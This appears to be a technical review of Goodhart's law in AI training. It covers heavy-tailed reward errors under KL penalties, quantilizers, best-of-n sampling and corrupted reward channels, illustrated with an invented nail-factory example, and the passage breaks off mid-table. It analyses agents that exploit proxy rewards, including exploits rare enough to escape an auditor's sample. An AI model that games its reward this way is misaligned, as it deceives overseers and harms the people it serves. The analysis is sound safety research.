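As t grows, the penalty shrinks because the agent exceeds t less and less often, while the logarithm of the probability ratio grows only slowly. If the agent exceeds t slightly more often, in proportion to 1/t^0.8, the gain in V grows without limit and the penalty still goes to zero. With an exponential tail, where the trusted policy exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the logarithm grows as fast as t, so the penalty for the original strategy stays at about 10 nats for every t.

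The last column assumes that U is sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the trusted policy. A divergence of D can then move U's average by at most σ√(2D), the same square-root relation as in Russo and Zou's inequality. The agent therefore gains a high proxy score and almost no true value, but it can't lose much true value either. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier account of the result, warns that this limit on losses disappears if U is heavy-tailed too. If the trusted policy very occasionally does enormous harm, the same construction can make that harm slightly more frequent, and the average loss can then be arbitrarily large with almost no KL penalty.

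Such an agent would also be hard to catch. At t = 1 million, an auditor who reads 10,000 of its outputs has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing unusual.

The theorem applies to language models because a model generates text one token at a time and receives a score for the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities. The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to keep raising both the proxy score and the divergence, which might allow the true score to rise as well. If U and W are independent, both have light tails and U has no upper limit, the best policy's expected true score rises without limit as β falls to zero.

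They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did with GPT-2. In their informal model, the agent can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme each exploit is. If the tail falls as 1/t³ and the agent exploits the proxy one time in 100, doubling the size of each exploit doubles the gain from exploits and adds only about 0.02 nats of divergence. To stay at the target, the agent can let the quality of its ordinary answers fall back towards that of the trusted policy.

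### Tests with artificial errors

Kwa and colleagues produced this failure deliberately. They treated a learned reward model as the true objective and trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, on a proxy that added a heavy-tailed bonus for the number of times the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the model filled its answers with "the", and the proxy score passed a billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this. They don't claim that heavy-tailed errors always lead to this failure.

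A simpler experiment drew N random pairs of true score and error, kept the pair with the highest proxy score, and repeated this for N up to 65,536. With normal errors, the true score of the chosen pair kept rising as N grew. With log-normal errors or errors from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails, it rose and then fell in all six combinations tested, and the fall usually began around N = 100 or 1,000. With a still heavier tail, it never rose much above zero.

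In the first two groups, the standard deviation of the errors was half that of the true scores. If the errors were independent of the true scores, as intended, the ordinary correlation between V and U was about 0.89. Many designers would be satisfied with that correlation, but it was the same in the runs that failed as in the runs that didn't.

### The tails of real reward models

Whether this matters for current training depends on what errors real reward models make. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

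The Pythia scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because a chat model is a much more plausible trusted policy than a source of random tokens. The Hill estimator uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly a tail falls off. Its estimate should stabilize if the tail is heavy, but it never did on the Llama texts.

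Random samples provide little evidence about the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one they report scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1,340). An agent that used it one time in 100 would diverge from Llama by about 13.4 nats and raise its average score by about 0.02 points. With the same divergence, it could pick only from the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's own texts, which would raise the average far more. They conclude that the rewards look light-tailed, but note that no search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

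Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers the true score, which shouldn't happen if the models' errors are light-tailed and independent of the true score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, but they allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

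### Errors that depend on the true score

Independence was the most doubtful assumption. Thomas and Kwa had in mind people who use an AI to write research proposals and keep those that human judges rate highly. One reader replied that a good judge is reliable on ordinary proposals but not on those containing superhumanly clever manipulation, so the judge's errors are nothing like independent noise.

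Even a mild dependence between U and the overestimate can remove the benefit of light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, U is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The overestimate is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when U lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If the overestimate had that normal distribution for every policy, a policy with V = 10 would have an expected U of 2, and raising the floor would always help. But here the proxy is exact for the best policies, so overestimates can't help them pass a high floor, and nearly every policy that passes is a mediocre one with U between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average of U as 0. It should be 1, because a higher U still makes passing easier among the mediocre policies, but with either limit, raising the floor eventually stops helping.

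Dependence between the error and the true score can also push the outcome far below the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the true score, U, runs from zero downward. The overestimate has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of U, but its tail is thicker for worse policies. The probability density of an overestimate of size x falls off as 1/x⁵ at U = 0 and as 1/x^4.1 at U = −9. Selecting for extreme proxy scores favours the policies with the thickest tails, so the expected true score falls without limit. Checking the mean and variance of the error at every value of U would not reveal the problem.

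Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence in detail. In the first, U and the overestimate are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high floor t,

E(U | V > t) ≈ t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 4 and b = 1, the multiplier is 0.80 if c = 0, 0.71 if c = 1 and exactly 1 if c = −1. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when both tails are light, but they assume that a is greater than b, which keeps a + c positive. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, and raising the floor makes the outcome steadily worse. Designers would have some warning in that case, because V and U would be negatively correlated even among ordinary policies, but they would have none in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction.

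In the second case, U is exponential with mean 1, and the overestimate has a power-law tail and tends to be largest when U is near zero. Raising the floor drives the expected true score towards zero, its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that, for a given floor, this happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, but a lighter tail also means that fewer policies pass the floor. Under their formulas, selecting the same share of policies, say the top 1 per cent, gives an expected U of about 0.01 for every tail thickness in the family, so the damage comes from the link between bad policies and large errors.

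### Strong, weak and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify cases by the correlation between V and U among the policies with the highest proxy scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative.

Among the policies that pass the floor, U and V can be negatively correlated, so that better policies score lower on average. Suppose the density of the overestimate falls as 1/x⁴ and the floor is 10. Policies with U = 0 need an overestimate of at least 10 to pass, and those that pass have an average V of 15. Policies with U = 1 need an overestimate of only 9, and those that pass have an average V of 14.5.

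This test detects trouble that a designer could see in data on top scorers, but it is a poor guide to where the true score ends up. With normal errors, the correlation goes to zero, which counts as weak under this test, even though the true score rises forever. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore classify cases by the eventual value of the true score, U. They call Goodhart's law benign if the correlation vanishes but U still reaches its maximum, weak if U stays below its maximum, and strong if U goes to its minimum.

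| True score and overestimate | Expected U as the floor rises | By correlation | By eventual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Evenly spread U, exponential error, independent | Reaches a plateau | Weak | Weak |
| Evenly spread U, power-law error, independent | Rises, then returns to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Error with the thickest tail for the worst policies | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

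The third row is the most likely to confuse readers of both papers. "Strong" there means designers would do better to stop earlier, whereas in the last row they would do better not to select at all.

As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that designers select no smaller a share of policies than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between V and U. For a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14 per cent. The rule comes from cases with an upper limit on U, and it can be far too cautious elsewhere. For a correlation of 0.89, designers following it would keep about half of all policies, but in most of Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed simulations the true score kept rising until N was about 100 or 1,000.

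For log-normal errors and an evenly spread U, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results show the true score rising, falling and then rising again to a new high, though they question the computation's reliability. Even if the second rise is real, the true score must eventually fall back to its average, because this case meets all of Thomas and Kwa's conditions.

### What designers can check

Designers can measure the tail of the proxy under a trusted policy by running the policy and recording its scores. But a sample of n scores gives them little information about events much rarer than one in n. In the invented example with rare errors, 99 per cent of the policies that score above 5 are errors, but a sample of 16,000 policies would contain a score above 5 only about half the time.

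The theorems also concern the tail of the error W, which designers can't observe without knowing U. A light-tailed V is good evidence that W is light-tailed, but not proof, because heavy tails in U and W could cancel. It is even harder to verify that U and W are independent. Designers can compare V with careful human judgements on ordinary policies, but the theorems concern scores so extreme that few or none of those policies reach them.

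In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from this uncertainty that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation does harm. The first claim goes further than the theorems, which prove that ruinous kinds of dependence exist. Nobody has shown how common these are. The second claim fits the evidence from Moskovitz and colleagues, who found such points only by measuring the true objective during training.

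According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, heavy tails should occur mainly where rewards depend on the outside world. Financial returns and personal wealth have them, and agents that exploit a bug in a physics simulator can produce values thousands of times larger than normal. An agent rewarded for its expected wealth might do best by pursuing a tiny chance of hacking its bank account to show more than $10¹⁰⁰.

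Instead of checking a condition, designers can impose one by limiting V, since a bounded score can't have a heavy tail. They can also replace the KL penalty with a limit on the probability ratio for each action, or with a χ² penalty, which penalizes large ratios more heavily. Bounding the score has a drawback if the true objective is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped profits, which would have no incentive to prefer a loss that just reached the limit to one that ruined its owner.

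## Does it help to draw actions from trusted behaviour?

A KL penalty can fail because the agent can make a very rare action thousands of times more common while barely increasing the penalty. A quantilizer limits how much more common any action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed the design as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that may crash the stock market while trying to make money on it.

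### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's actions by their proxy score V, highest first. It goes down the list, adding up how often the trusted policy takes each action, until the total reaches q. It then picks one of these actions at random, with probability proportional to how often the trusted policy takes it.

Let p(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Actions above the cut-off get Q(a) = p(a)/q, and those below it get zero. The action at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, which is never more than p(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and no harm is negative, then multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

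expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted policy.

Suppose the trusted policy in the nail factory is a human foreman who chooses one plan each day. His habits are invented.

| Plan | How often he chooses it | V (straight pieces) | U (true nails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the machines off | 30% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Make nails for a normal shift | 60% | 1,300 | 1,300 |
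| Make nails for a long shift | 9.9% | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Buy all the metal and cut it into rods | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0 |

With q = 0.1, the top tenth of his behaviour consists of cutting rods and running long shifts. The quantilizer therefore cuts rods on 1 per cent of days and runs a long shift on the other 99 per cent.

| q | Days spent on rods | Average V | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the foreman) | 0.1% | 1,239 | 1,229 |
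| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1,357 | 1,337 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1,585 | 1,485 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2,350 | 1,350 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

At q = 0.001 the quantilizer does the same as a maximiser. The bound permits this because it allows the quantilizer to take an action up to a thousand times as often as the trusted behaviour does, so an action that the trusted behaviour includes one day in a thousand can happen every day.

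### The proxy doesn't have to be any good

The derivation of the bound makes only one assumption about harm, which is that the trusted policy does little of it on average. It doesn't use any connection between V and U.

The proxy V = −U is a good test of this because it makes a maximiser choose the worst possible policy. Harm here is the number of nails by which a plan falls short of the 1,000 the district has when the machines are off. The foreman's average harm is 0.1 per cent of 1,000, or one nail a day, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can do at most ten nails of harm a day on average. With V = −U, it picks from the worst tenth of the foreman's behaviour, which consists of the rods and some of the idle days. The district then averages 990 nails a day, so the harm is exactly the maximum of ten.

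The harm is also ten with the original proxy, because the agent still cuts rods on 1 per cent of days. The better proxy raises the average from 990 nails to 1,485 but does not reduce the harm.

Marklund and colleagues' minimum for how much information the proxy must contain applies to an agent that maximises the proxy over every outcome it could bring about. A quantilizer can work with a less informative proxy because the trusted policy already contains much of the information. For example, the foreman hardly ever buys all the metal, presumably because he knows that people need nails.

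### The worst case

The ratio limit is also the best response when designers know only that V overestimates U by at most a small amount, k, on average under the trusted policy. In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor (2016) models this case by letting an adversary choose any true objective that satisfies the bound, while the agent maximises the true score it can guarantee.

The adversary's best strategy is to put all the permitted error on one action. If the trusted policy takes an action with probability p(a), the proxy can overestimate that action by k/p(a) without breaking the limit. An agent that takes it with probability P(a) then loses P(a) × k/p(a). The adversary picks the action with the largest ratio, so the guaranteed true score is

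average V under P − k × the largest value of P(a)/p(a).

If the ratio is limited to 1/q, the agent does best by raising it to that limit for the highest-scoring actions and never taking the others, which is what a quantilizer does. The remaining choice is q, and if no value of q guarantees more than doing nothing, the agent should do nothing.

The foreman's proxy overestimates by 10,000 on one day in 1,000, so k is 10. With q = 0.1, the guarantee is 1,585 − 10 × 10 = 1,485, and no other q does better. This guarantee equals the actual average because the example is the worst case, with all the error on the highest-scoring plan. If the designers knew only that k was at most 239, no q would guarantee 1,000 nails, and the agent should leave the machines off.

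According to a comment in *Explained simply quantilizers*, this optimality result matters more than the general idea of staying near a safe policy, which ordinary RLHF already uses. The result suits designers who can point to safe behaviour but can say nothing about harm except that it is never negative.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens if the proxy can also underestimate. If it can do so only by a limited amount, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee. Without such a limit, huge errors in opposite directions can cancel in the trusted policy's average. Suppose a plan that the foreman chooses one day in 100 is better than its proxy score by 100,000 nails, and one that he chooses one day in 1,000 is worse by a million. His average error is zero, but a quantilizer that keeps the second plan and drops the first has no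 protection. Carey proves that in this case only copying the trusted policy exactly retains a guarantee. If the proxy can underestimate without limit but overestimates by at most a known amount, the best guarantee comes from either copying the trusted policy or maximising the proxy, never from anything in between.

Ordinary human behaviour may be unsafe to draw from, because small actions can have large consequences that nobody foresees. People accept this risk because the good and bad consequences roughly cancel. A quantilizer choosing among such actions could keep most of the bad consequences and lose the good ones. The trusted behaviour therefore has to do little harm even when its benefits are not counted.

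In *When to use quantilization*, Carey's reason for thinking that it helps to draw actions from trusted behaviour is that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't overlook mistakes he often makes himself. This is plausible for a careful person in a familiar job.

### Choosing q from evidence

Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, argues that designers should set q by how reliable they know the proxy to be. A machine learning tool for this is the generalization bound, an upper limit on a model's average error on new data of the same kind as its training data. The simplest way to get one is to test the model on examples it didn't see in training.

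Gillen's agent has a probability distribution over possible true objectives, which it might learn from people's ratings of outcomes. The generalization bound limits how badly that distribution can fit the true objective under normal behaviour. The agent uses this bound to work out how badly the distribution could fit under any other behaviour, then chooses the policy with the best worst case. The result is often a quantilizer. Sometimes the agent also avoids the highest-scoring policies because its estimates for them are too noisy.

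Bounds of this kind can be loose. Gillen cites a theoretical limit of about 16 per cent on the error of a program that reads handwritten digits, when its real error is about 1.8 per cent. If the bound in the nail factory were similarly loose, the designers could prove only k ≤ 90 instead of k ≤ 10. The best guarantee would then come from q = 0.7, and the average would fall from 1,485 nails to 1,326. This loss is moderate, and the result is still better than the foreman's. But Gillen expects the method to restrict capable agents severely until people get much better at teaching machines what they value, and admits that this would tempt designers to bypass it. A quantilizer might also build a maximiser to do its work, as Armstrong feared a satisficer might.

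One commenter on Gillen's post made the good objection to optimality arguments in general that almost any way of restraining an agent, including a KL penalty, is the best response to some worst-case problem. Designers therefore need a reason to think their ignorance has the particular form that makes quantilizing optimal. People can at least state Taylor's assumption plainly and look for evidence about it.

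### The trusted policy hidden in a satisficer

A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable policies is a quantilizer too. In the earlier example with 1,000 policies, 100 passed the floor and 30 of those were harmful. Picking one of the 100 at random is the same as quantilizing with q = 0.1 from a trusted policy that chooses evenly among all 1,000. If no other policies were harmful, the trusted policy would do harm 3 per cent of the time and the satisficer ten times as often, or 30 per cent of the time.

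The bound holds for an even choice among policies, but nobody has a reason to trust such a choice. Its harm depends on how the designers happened to list the policies, as with the separate start times. An even choice is also useless in most realistic settings. If the policies are computer programs, an even choice among strings of 1,000 bits produces any particular program one time in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. To find one specific useful program, an agent needs a q of about 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes 1/q so large that the bound rules out almost nothing.

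A critic of quantilizers concluded on these grounds that they are really perfect optimisers, restricted only to plans that fit in log₂(1/q) bits. That seems right if the trusted policy chooses uniformly among programs, but the same limit is much more reassuring if the trusted policy is a human. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 resembles a person whose random impulses a superintelligence can influence with a two-bit message. The superintelligence can make him unusually clever or unlucky, but he still acts in ways he sometimes would without it.

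Choosing uniformly at random can have a guarantee if designers know enough about the options. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In a corrupt state, the observed reward differs from the true one. In one of the paper's examples, an AI playing a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, where it kept hitting the same targets and lost every race.

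They measure an agent by its regret, meaning how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the environment. Their no-free-lunch theorem is that, if any corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs every true reward R with its opposite, 1 − R, much as Armstrong pairs W with −W, and uses a pattern of corruption that makes the two look identical to the agent. Whatever the agent does, its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so it can't do well in both. For example, a robot that gets a high reward for standing in the shower can't tell whether the corrupt reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

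Everitt and colleagues then add three assumptions, given here for the case where no state is certain to be safe:

- At most m of the N states are corrupt.
- The agent can reach any state and stay there.
- High true rewards are common. For any level δ, at most a share δ of states have a true reward below δ.

These are generous, but they don't protect an agent that maximises the observed reward, or one that treats the observed reward as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. In the worst case, both can end up in a corrupt state for ever, with an average regret of 1 − 1/N. The second agent fails because it can't learn which states are corrupt, so it chooses the state whose observed value looks best, and that state may be corrupt.

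Their quantilising agent visits every state, then picks one evenly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)N states pass, and at most m of them are corrupt, so

average true reward ≥ δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

The best choice is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which limits the regret to 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, δ is 0.968 and at least 3.2 per cent of states pass. The agent picks a corrupt one at most 3.2 per cent of the time, and its regret is at most 0.06. The limit rises to 0.19 if 1 per cent are corrupt and to 0.53 if 10 per cent are.

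This agent is a random-choice satisficer with a floor at δ. Its guarantee comes from the assumption that good states far outnumber corrupt ones, not from a trusted policy. It still matters whether the agent randomises over states, actions or policies. In another of their examples, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that randomises over actions nearly always reaches the corrupt state, whereas one that randomises over states does so half the time. Choosing evenly among high-scoring policies fails for a similar reason, since many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state.

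Everitt and colleagues find a better solution where the agent can learn about a state without being in it, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. If only the agent's current state can distort the reports it receives, and at most m states do so, the agent can learn a state's true reward from a majority vote of more than 2m reports, each received in a different state. A single report received in a state known to be safe is also enough. In either case, the agent doesn't need to randomise.

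### Repeated decisions

Suppose a trusted policy causes a disaster in one decision in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then causes one in at most one decision in 10,000. That may be acceptable once. But if the agent makes 10,000 independent decisions at that rate, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

The trusted policy would have about a 1 per cent chance over the same period. To keep the agent's total chance below 5 per cent, the designers would have to raise q to about 0.2, which would make the agent only slightly more selective than the people whose actions it draws on.

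This calculation assumes that each decision does its own harm, but decisions can also be harmful only in combination. Suppose the trusted policy picks two numbers at random between 0 and 1, and the proxy is their sum. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately with q = 1/8 always picks two numbers above 0.875, which the trusted policy does one time in 64. If harm comes only from such pairs, the agent does 64 times as much of it. An agent that quantilizes the pair as a whole picks from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than eight times as likely. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.01, a particular sequence can become 100¹⁰ times as likely, which is too large a factor to limit harm in practice.

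In one extreme example, a trading program's trusted policy buys or sells one share at random each minute. Another computer happens to record every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. An agent could use its trades to write the code for a dangerous AI while making each trade only twice as likely as it is under the trusted policy. An agent that quantilized each trade by its profit would have no reason to do this, but limiting how much more likely each trade can become wouldn't prevent it.

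Designers can avoid the problem by quantilizing whole courses of action, though an agent can't realistically choose a year of actions in one draw. Gillen suggests that the agent calculate the quantilized distribution over complete plans and then draw one action at a time from it, given the actions so far. This keeps the limit on whole plans, but the distribution is hard to calculate. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead extends quantilizing to tasks in which each action changes the agent's next situation. It gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that the harms of separate steps are independent.

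### Best-of-n sampling

*Quantilization*, a reference page, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Best-of-n sampling, a close relative, is commonly used with language models. A model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-n sampling obeys the quantilizer's bound with 1/q = n. An answer can be chosen only if the model writes it at least once in n attempts, which is at most n times as likely as writing it in one. No answer therefore becomes more than n times as likely, and expected harm grows at most n-fold. If expected harm under trusted behaviour is one in a million, best-of-100 has a limit of one in 10,000, the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Best-of-100 selects slightly less strongly, because about 37 per cent of its chosen answers fall below the model's top 1 per cent.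 On average, its chosen answer beats 99.0 per cent of the model's answers, against 99.5 per cent for the quantilizer.

The limit is useful only for rare harms. If 5 per cent of a model's answers have a fault that the reward model scores highly, the limit reaches 100 per cent at n = 20. A larger n can therefore make the answers steadily worse without breaking any guarantee, and this does happen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) that best-of-n over-optimises the proxy when n is large.

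Khalaf and colleagues study how the average true score changes as n grows. Their main theorem shows that it either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. A designer who finds a peak therefore knows that it is the only one.

They state this for any bounded true score, which seems too strong. Suppose the true score is 1 for the bottom 90 per cent of answers by proxy score, 0 from there to the top 0.1 per cent, 1 from there to the top one in a million, and 0 above that. The average true score is then 0.90 at n = 1, 0.07 at n = 30, 0.99 at n = 10,000 and almost 0 at n = 10 million. For best-of-n, the single peak follows if the true score rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. That may be the usual case, but it is a further assumption about the error.

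One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, generated by a small language model. The proxy equalled the true score for most answers, but the relationship was reversed at the top. Even when only the top 5 per cent were affected, choosing less aggressively raised the average true score by about 10 per cent over best-of-n, starting at about n = 50. This is because, at n = 50, the best-of-n winner has a 92 per cent chance of coming from the top 5 per cent.

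A second experiment used reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. A separate reward model replaced human judgement and provided the true score. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell. In others, optimising the proxy lowered the true score from the start, so it was best to leave the model unchanged.

Their remedy is to find the peak and stay there, either by choosing n or by keeping n fixed and picking among the n answers at random with a preference for high scores. A third method draws a random number of answers, which approximates the best trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence very closely. All three methods can select only an answer that has been drawn, so the limit on rare harm still holds, with the average number of answers replacing n in the third. Finding the peak requires a sample of true scores, as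 it did for Moskovitz and colleagues, but limiting rare harm does not.

### When the trusted policy is a learned imitation

In practice, the agent draws its actions from a model trained to imitate people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* calls this the natural way to build a quantilizer, but doubts that it helps much, because the quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the same extent that it is more powerful. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since an agent with q = 0.001 needs about 1,000 draws to find one action in the top 0.1%.

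Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations of three computer games. In each game, an agent could exploit the proxy. For example, one proxy rewarded a jumping robot for leaning forward, so an agent that maximised it leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations, and they beat the maximisers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of these was pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey had 380 pinball demonstrations, so the top 1 per cent provided only about four games to learn from.

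A learned copy of a trusted policy contains errors, and a quantilizer can multiply their frequency. Suppose a model imitates a careful person perfectly 99.99 per cent of the time, but does something disastrous that the person never would in the remaining 0.01 per cent. It scores only about 0.0001 nats per action worse than a perfect imitation on the usual measure of predictive accuracy, a difference few tests would detect. If the proxy ranks the disaster highly, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it in 1 per cent of decisions. Sampling from the person's actual behaviour would limit the rate to 100 times the person's own, which is zero.

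Adding demonstrations helps slowly. To be 95 per cent confident that a policy does a certain harm less than once in a million actions, designers need about three million examples without that harm. The examples also have to come from the conditions in which the agent will work. Gillen similarly notes that generalization bounds provide little information about situations that never occur in the training data.

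*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that a KL penalty keeps close to a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person. A good Bayesian predictor doesn't rule out behaviour merely because it is missing from its data. In an unprecedented situation, it has little evidence about what the person would do, so it gives a fair amount of probability to many simple courses of action, including some that the person would never take. A capable agent may be able to create such situations, in which it can pursue its reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitation. Cohen and colleagues consider current systems too weak to fail in exactly this way, though their experiment with fine-tuning a language model suggests that the result may matter in practice.

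They wrote about KL penalties, but a limit on probability ratios has the same weakness, because it caps each action at a multiple of the probability that the imitation would take it, not the probability that the person would. Their alternative is a more cautious imitation, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. If one model gives an action a probability of 0.002 and another gives it zero, the imitation never takes it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the person for help with the remaining probability. It would ask most often in unfamiliar situations, where the person may not know what to do either.

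## What must be known about the error or the available policies?

Quantilizers and cautious imitation both depend on a trusted policy. Designers without one need other knowledge, such as how large the error W can get, how quickly it changes between similar policies, or enough about the available policies to exclude those on which the proxy V is badly wrong.

### An error that is small everywhere

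Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than ε, so that |U(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε for every policy. Let π_U be the policy with the highest true score. Then

U(π*) ≥ V(π*) − ε ≥ V(π_U) − ε

V(π_U) − ε ≥ U(π_U) − 2ε.

The middle step of the first line holds because π* has the highest proxy score, and the other steps use the limit on the error. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy. If the count of straight pieces were always within 50 of the count of true nails, the district would lose at most 100 nails, however capable the agent was.

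Wentworth uses this bound to argue that Goodhart's law is a failure of generalisation, not of approximation. A proxy that is equally rough everywhere does little harm. A proxy that causes a disaster has to be far off somewhere, and typically it works well in one region but isn't even approximately right outside it. For example, the nail factory's proxy is exact for ordinary nails but wrong by 10,000 for rods.

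One reader replied that some quantities are impossible to compute even approximately, and suspected that the value function of a powerful AI is one of them. If that's right, the proof still holds, but its premise is harder to establish. Tests on ordinary policies can't establish it, because the limit has to hold for every policy the agent could choose.

The error bound only has to hold for the policies the agent can choose. If designers can find a set of policies on which the error is at most ε, they can restrict the agent to that set and let it maximise the proxy. The policy it chooses will then score within 2ε of the best policy in the set on the true objective. A floor on the proxy score doesn't produce such a set. In the nail factory, any floor that allows ordinary nails also allows the rods.

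### An error that changes gradually

The error may be large in places but similar for similar policies. Suppose that the errors of two policies at distance d from each other differ by at most L × d. The designers see π* fail, and its true score is m below that of the default. For any policy π at distance d from π*,

U(π) = V(π) + W(π) ≤ V(π*) + W(π*) + L × d = U(π*) + L × d.

Every policy less than m/L away from π* is therefore worse than the default, so one failure rules them all out. The designers need to know L to draw this conclusion, just as they needed to know the correlation ρ between the errors in the earlier example with two exploits.

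With this knowledge, the nail factory's designers would have needed far fewer bans. If the agent cuts all the district's metal into rods, each extra centimetre of length changes the error by at most about 2,020. The failure at 4.95 cm left the district 1,000 nails short, so it rules out every longer rod up to about 5.44 cm. At that rate, 24 failures cover the range of lengths that took 231 separate bans.

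The assumption fails at one point. A rod of 4.94 cm is too short to count, so cutting the metal to that length scores zero on the proxy, and the error jumps from −10,000 to 0. This jump is harmless because the agent has no reason to cut such rods. But any proxy with a pass mark has jumps like this, and no finite L is large enough across a jump.

Gradual change also helps much less when policies can differ in many ways. Suppose a policy is described by several numbers between 0 and 1, and each failure rules out one cell that is 0.1 wide in every dimension. With two numbers there are 100 cells. With ten there are 10 billion, and testing one per second would take about 317 years. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten.

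The number of cells needed depends on how many of the ten numbers affect the error. If only two do, and the designers know which two, 100 cells are enough again. Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues gives a similar saving for outcomes known to share a true score. The designers can also ignore cells where the proxy score is low, because the agent has no reason to visit them. But even 100 failures would be far too many if each were a catastrophe.

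### The angle between the proxy and the true objective

Optimising a proxy often raises the true score at first and then lowers it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically and uses the explanation to decide when to stop training.

The agent has finitely many situations and actions. Each action in each situation has a visit count, which is how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps given less weight. These counts are the coordinates of a point that represents the policy. The policy's score is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that action in that situation, so it is a linear function of the point. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner represents a deterministic policy, which never chooses at random.

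A reward function corresponds to the direction in the polytope in which its score rises fastest. The angle θ between the directions of the proxy and the true objective measures how much they disagree. The angle is zero exactly when the two rank all policies in the same order.

An invented example needs only two dimensions. Each morning, the factory's agent can mend a jammed machine, which adds 500 nails to the day's output. Each afternoon, it can cut up some finished nails, which adds 100 straight pieces but destroys 100 nails. If it mends with probability x and cuts with probability y, its gains over doing neither are

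V = 500x + 100y and U = 500x − 100y.

The polytope is a square, and the angle between the two directions is 22.6°. Training starts with x and y both at 0.5 and always moves in the direction that raises V fastest.

| Stage of training | x | y | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
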